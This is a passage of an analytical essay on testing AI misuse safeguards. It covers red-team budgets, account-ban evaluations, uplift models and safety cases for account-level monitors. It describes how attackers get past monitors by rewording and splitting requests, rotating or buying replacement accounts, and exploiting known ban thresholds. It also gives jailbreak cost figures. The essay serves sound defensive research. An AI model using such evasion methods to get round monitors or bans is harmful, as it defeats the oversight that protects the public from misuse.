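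Security teams sometimes need to build a demonstration exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under a programme for approved defenders. Most of the shortfall under the standard safeguards therefore comes from restrictions rather than lack of ability, and a refusal rate averaged over all traffic would hide this gap.

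A provider could report most of a red team's budget and results in a short paragraph. Suppose five outside testers, who saw only refusals, each spent 40 hours attacking a frozen account-level monitor. Out of 20 tasks, they completed an average of 2 with one account per tester, 7 with ten accounts and 13 with a hundred. Each account cost $12 and took 20 minutes to open, and the monitor refused 6% of matched controls. A reader could then calculate that a hundred accounts would cost $1,200 and take about 33 hours to open, nearly as long as the attack itself.

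The tested version should also match the one that customers use. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier is sound. A provider that repairs the monitor during a test should report results for each version separately, then freeze the last version and bring in new testers to test it.

### What providers have reason to withhold

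OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal safeguards report and withholds details that could help attackers. It has also shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected outsiders instead of publishing them. Brown and colleagues likewise offer the BSD questions only under controlled access.

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that an attacker could use directly, such as the length of a monitor's window or wording that got past it. If a provider announced that a fourth flag within 30 days leads to a ban, an attacker could stop after three. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON became more successful with full knowledge of the design, which shows that such information can matter.

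Brown and colleagues reply that suppressing attack methods would probably hold back work on countermeasures, and that the benefit of informing researchers outweighs the added risk. A budget also reveals much less than a method. The number of testers, their hours and the price of an account help readers judge how hard the attack was without showing them how to repeat it.

Attackers can use a published success curve to judge whether an attempt is likely to be worthwhile, which is a real drawback if the monitor is weak. But determined attackers can find this out by running their own tests, as the lab that tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning did. Customers and regulators usually cannot run such tests, so withholding the curve may leave them knowing less than the attackers do.

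A provider can fix the weaknesses before publishing the curve and give the exact thresholds and successful attacks only to outside evaluators. The UK and US government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI have already red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Evaluators with access to the full results could also check that the public summary describes them fairly.

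## From red-team effort and account bans to a risk estimate

Suppose a red team needs 40 hours and ten accounts to get past a monitor. Whether that is hard enough depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues show how their imaginary developer could combine these quantities in a safety case, a structured argument that the expected harm from misuse stays below a set threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible approach.

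### Charging testers for bans

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a plausible attack. Red-teamers then try to get the information behind each request, in any order. They can reword a request, split it into parts and combine pieces of answers from many conversations, so the test allows decomposition attacks. A grader scores each result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Plotting the requests each red-teamer fulfils against the time spent evading safeguards gives that red-teamer's evasion-cost curve.

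In this main evaluation, testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, and each ban adds the time penalty described earlier. A separate test, the ban evaluation, sets the penalty, and experts adjust its result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. If a tester fulfils ten requests in 30 hours, would have lost two accounts, and would have needed 15 hours to replace each, the adjusted curve shows ten requests at 60 hours.

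The developer also has to stop testers from exploiting one jailbreak faster than a real attacker would. In the example, the production system updates using newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, and experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day. A tester could get through the whole set of requests between daily updates, so the test system also updates after every three successes.

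Clymer and colleagues say the ban evaluation needs to run only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the market for accounts can change while the checks stay the same. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who offer AI access for 70% to 90% less than standard subscription prices. One seller, which pools promotional cloud credits, had nearly 900 active users.

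The ban evaluation also has to establish how often a returning attacker faces a check, since a provider may not check everyone. Suppose a check takes five days to get past, but the provider applies it to only one in ten new accounts, chosen at random. If opening an account takes an hour, an attacker who abandons any checked account and opens another will have an unchecked one in about 1.1 hours on average. Checking the most suspicious-looking accounts would work better, provided they include those of attackers returning after a ban.

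### From hours to expected damage

The next step, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts time into risk. It uses three curves for an attacker's chance of success after spending time t on an attempt:

- p_none(t) applies if the developer does not release the assistant.
- p_pre(t) applies if the developer releases it without safeguards.
- p_post(t) applies if the developer releases it with safeguards.

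Experts estimate the first two, partly from tests of what the assistant can do. The third follows from the red-team results. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and let E(r) be the time needed to evade safeguards for r requests. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who has r answers is equally likely to succeed in both cases, but safeguards make those answers take E(r) longer to collect.

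The risk in each case is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist before giving up. The integral is the chance of success averaged over those durations. The assistant's uplift is the risk with p_post minus the risk with p_none.

Equation 2 in the paper, which gives the risk without the assistant, uses p_pre where the definitions require p_none. Anyone who copied the equation would compare the guarded assistant with an unguarded one, so almost any safeguard would make releasing the assistant appear to reduce crime.

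### A worked example

Suppose a harmful task takes 50 requests. An attacker who makes 10 a day finishes in five days without safeguards. Anyone who finishes has a 40% chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier has none. Without the assistant, the same work takes 60 days. (Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, a minimum this example ignores.)

The safeguards add two hours to each of the 50 requests, or 12.5 eight-hour days in total. The attacker also loses four accounts and needs five days to replace each one. E(50) is therefore 12.5 + 20 = 32.5 days, and the task takes 37.5 days instead of five.

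Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $10 million of damage. Suppose also that attackers persist for 20 days on average, and that the share who last at least t days is e^(−t/20). The expected damage per year is then $40 million times the share who last long enough to finish.

| Situation | Days evading safeguards | Days replacing accounts | Total days | Attackers who last that long | Expected damage per year |
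|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 60 | 5% | $2.0 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0 | 0 | 5 | 78% | $31.2 million |
| Safeguards, accounts replaced one at a time | 12.5 | 20 | 37.5 | 15% | $6.1 million |
| Safeguards, all four replacements sought after the first ban | 12.5 | 5 | 22.5 | 32% | $13.0 million |
| Safeguards, replacements bought in an hour each | 12.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 41% | $16.3 million |
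| Same, with five programs sharing the evasion work | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 67% | $26.8 million |

If the developer's limit is $5 million of added damage a year, the assistant passes when attackers replace accounts one at a time, because its uplift is $4.1 million. It fails in the last three rows, although the same monitor flags the attacker just as often. The misprinted formula would give −$25 million instead of $4.1 million.

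The example also shows that the time an attacker loses to a ban can be work or waiting. If an identity review takes five days, the attacker may work for an hour and wait for the rest. Four bans then take only four hours from an attacker who gives up after a certain amount of work, even if replacement accounts are not for sale, but they take 20 days from one with a deadline. The ban evaluation should therefore record work and waiting separately, and the experts who estimate attackers' persistence need to know which one they are estimating.

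Averages can mislead too. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random quantity because some testers are much faster than others. Suppose half of attackers need five extra days and half need 60. The average is still 32.5 days, but 61% of the fast group and 4% of the slow group would last long enough to finish. Expected damage is then $12.9 million, more than twice the figure in the table. The developer has to use the full distribution of red-team results in the calculation, which is hard with only a handful of testers.

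### Whether ban costs add up

The worked example first charged the attacker five days for every ban. That is right only if each new account needs its own scarce resource, such as a phone number or an identity document. The earlier formula for shared phone numbers, K/m + c per account, assumes that the attacker uses each number fully. For any number of accounts g, Maleki and colleagues give the total cost as

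K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c,

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up. Let the shared resource take five days to obtain (K) and support five accounts (m), and let each account take another hour (c). The attacker's four replacement accounts then take 5.5 days, compared with 20.5 days if each needs its own document. A fifth account would add an hour, but a sixth would add five days and an hour.

This formula covers accounts that exist at the same time, and Maleki and colleagues leave out the case where someone reuses a resource after a ban. If the provider bans the phone number or document along with the account, the attacker has to pay K again, so the total cost grows with each ban. Later bans could also cost the attacker more than earlier ones, since each gives the provider another chance to recognise the attacker. A ban evaluation could settle this by timing the first, fifth and tenth return separately.

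Running accounts in parallel takes little skill. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into unauthorised interfaces for other software. They traced 1,588 routes to a model, of which 304 (19.1%) could select or rotate accounts. These projects mostly aim to get around free usage limits, not bans, but an attacker could use the same feature to switch to a second account as soon as the first stopped working.

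Published ban counts do not measure how quickly attackers return. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. Better detection could explain the rise, but so could banned users opening more replacement accounts. To estimate how much a ban hinders an attacker, a provider would need to know how many accounts belonged to people it had banned before.

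In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says that account bans do not yet provide much assurance because people can make new accounts. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of around $500, which a banned user would lose if they had not yet spent it. Clymer and colleagues' novice has less than $30,000, enough for at most 59 such deposits. The same money would pay for about 115,000 text-message verifications at the average US price of $0.26 each.

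### Attackers who are not novices

Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a claim, based on expert judgement, that the assistant could push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. That may be reasonable for some weapons risks, where a state already has experts, but not for the espionage and distillation campaigns described earlier, which were run by a state-sponsored group and by AI companies. A provider worried about those campaigns would need different red teams and different estimates of persistence.

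Novices can also buy or copy an expert's work. To account for this, the safety case gives red-teamers a cash budget and access to the internet and black markets, and has the developer buy jailbreaks that become cheap enough for novices. Finding a jailbreak can also be cheap for some models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of known techniques and estimated the average cost of finding one that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of harm. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

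These differences between providers complicate the baseline. Suppose attackers can finish the task in the worked example in 20 days with a rival's poorly guarded assistant, compared with 37.5 days with the developer's own. The developer's assistant then provides zero uplift, because attackers will use the rival's, but the expected damage is $14.7 million a year. If both companies had equally weak safeguards, each could cite the other's assistant and claim zero uplift.

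One way to prevent this is to compare every assistant with a world without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes this approach for cyber and biological misuse, separating the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds. It also argues that companies should base misuse thresholds on expected harm. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which gives developers a common scale of harm.

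### What time leaves out

Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. In its nine risk models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase in risk. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones in these models. The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions, so it is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are.

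Clymer and colleagues anticipate such objections. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is hard to do, because a choice that looks cautious can understate the risk. Suppose the assistant in the worked example raises the number of attempts from 10 to 15 a year. A cautious developer might use 15 throughout, which gives an uplift of $9.2 million − $3.0 million = $6.2 million. But there would have been only 10 attempts without the assistant, so the true uplift is $9.2 million − $2.0 million = $7.2 million. Using 15 throughout understates the risk by $1 million because it also raises the baseline.

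Another assumption is that attackers need a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. This fits a laboratory project that takes months, but not distillation, where every extra answer has some value. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. Decomposition attacks may be such a case, since those replayed in Sun and colleagues' study needed only two to six pieces each. With so few requests, a monitor has little chance to ban the attacker, and the time lost to a ban hardly matters.

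### Whether a month is enough to respond

Safeguards can weaken after release as more people look for ways around them. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises to fix any problem, or restrict access, within a month of identifying it. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and test it with a simulation. Attackers begin at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month deadline is short enough.

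The three-month figure depends on how long an attempt takes. In the worked example, an attacker needs only five days once the safeguards fail, so annualised damage would rise from $6 million to about $31 million within a week. Clymer and colleagues agree that a month would be too slow in such cases and leave fast-moving threats to future work. They also advise developers to practise their response before release.

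The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. People often share jailbreaks online, where the red team can find them, but someone who has found a good way to split a task across accounts may never mention it. If the developer takes ten weeks to notice and a month to respond, more than three months have passed, so time to detection has to count towards the deadline. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak does not attract new attackers, which seems unlikely if the jailbreak is public and easy to use.

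Faster repair can also discourage attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender chooses how much to invest in discovering and repairing compromises, and an attacker responds. When attacks took few resources, allowing the defender to invest in faster repair as well as discovery reduced the expected time of compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units. Part of the reduction came from attackers putting in less effort, because a successful attack would not last long. Similarly, Gleave says that retraining a main model is slow and expensive, but providers can quickly retrain the separate classifiers around it, which limits how long anyone can exploit a new jailbreak.

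### Use and criticism since 2025

Some developers and outside researchers have begun using parts of this approach to turn safeguard tests into estimates of remaining risk, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report describes combining the effort needed to get past safeguards with experts' estimates of how many adversaries exist and how much time they would spend, then checking which inputs affect the result most.

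Anthropic's May 2025 report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 models is a close real-world counterpart. It covers red-teaming, the response to new jailbreaks and whether the safeguards are sufficient overall, and warns that their effectiveness may change over time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judges that Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence of robustness, but not a full, valid safety case. Anthropic has since begun publishing regular risk reports, most recently in August 2026. No developer seems to have published an evaluation of account bans and used the result to calculate expected harm.

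Some critics object to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. It also discusses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The worked example shows why the worry about paper safety is reasonable, since a developer who wanted a result below $5 million could get it by assuming that attackers replace their accounts one at a time.

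Better data would leave less room for such choices. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should directly measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. These studies could replace some of the expert guesses behind p_none and p_pre. They would be less useful for estimating how long real attackers persist, because study volunteers have different reasons to give up.

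Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that too many conservative assumptions could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. For account-level monitors, comparing rows in a table like the one above may be the most useful part of the exercise. In that example, making accounts cheap to replace added about $10 million a year to expected damage, so the provider would learn more from checking the price of an account than from refining its estimate of the hours spent on each evasion.
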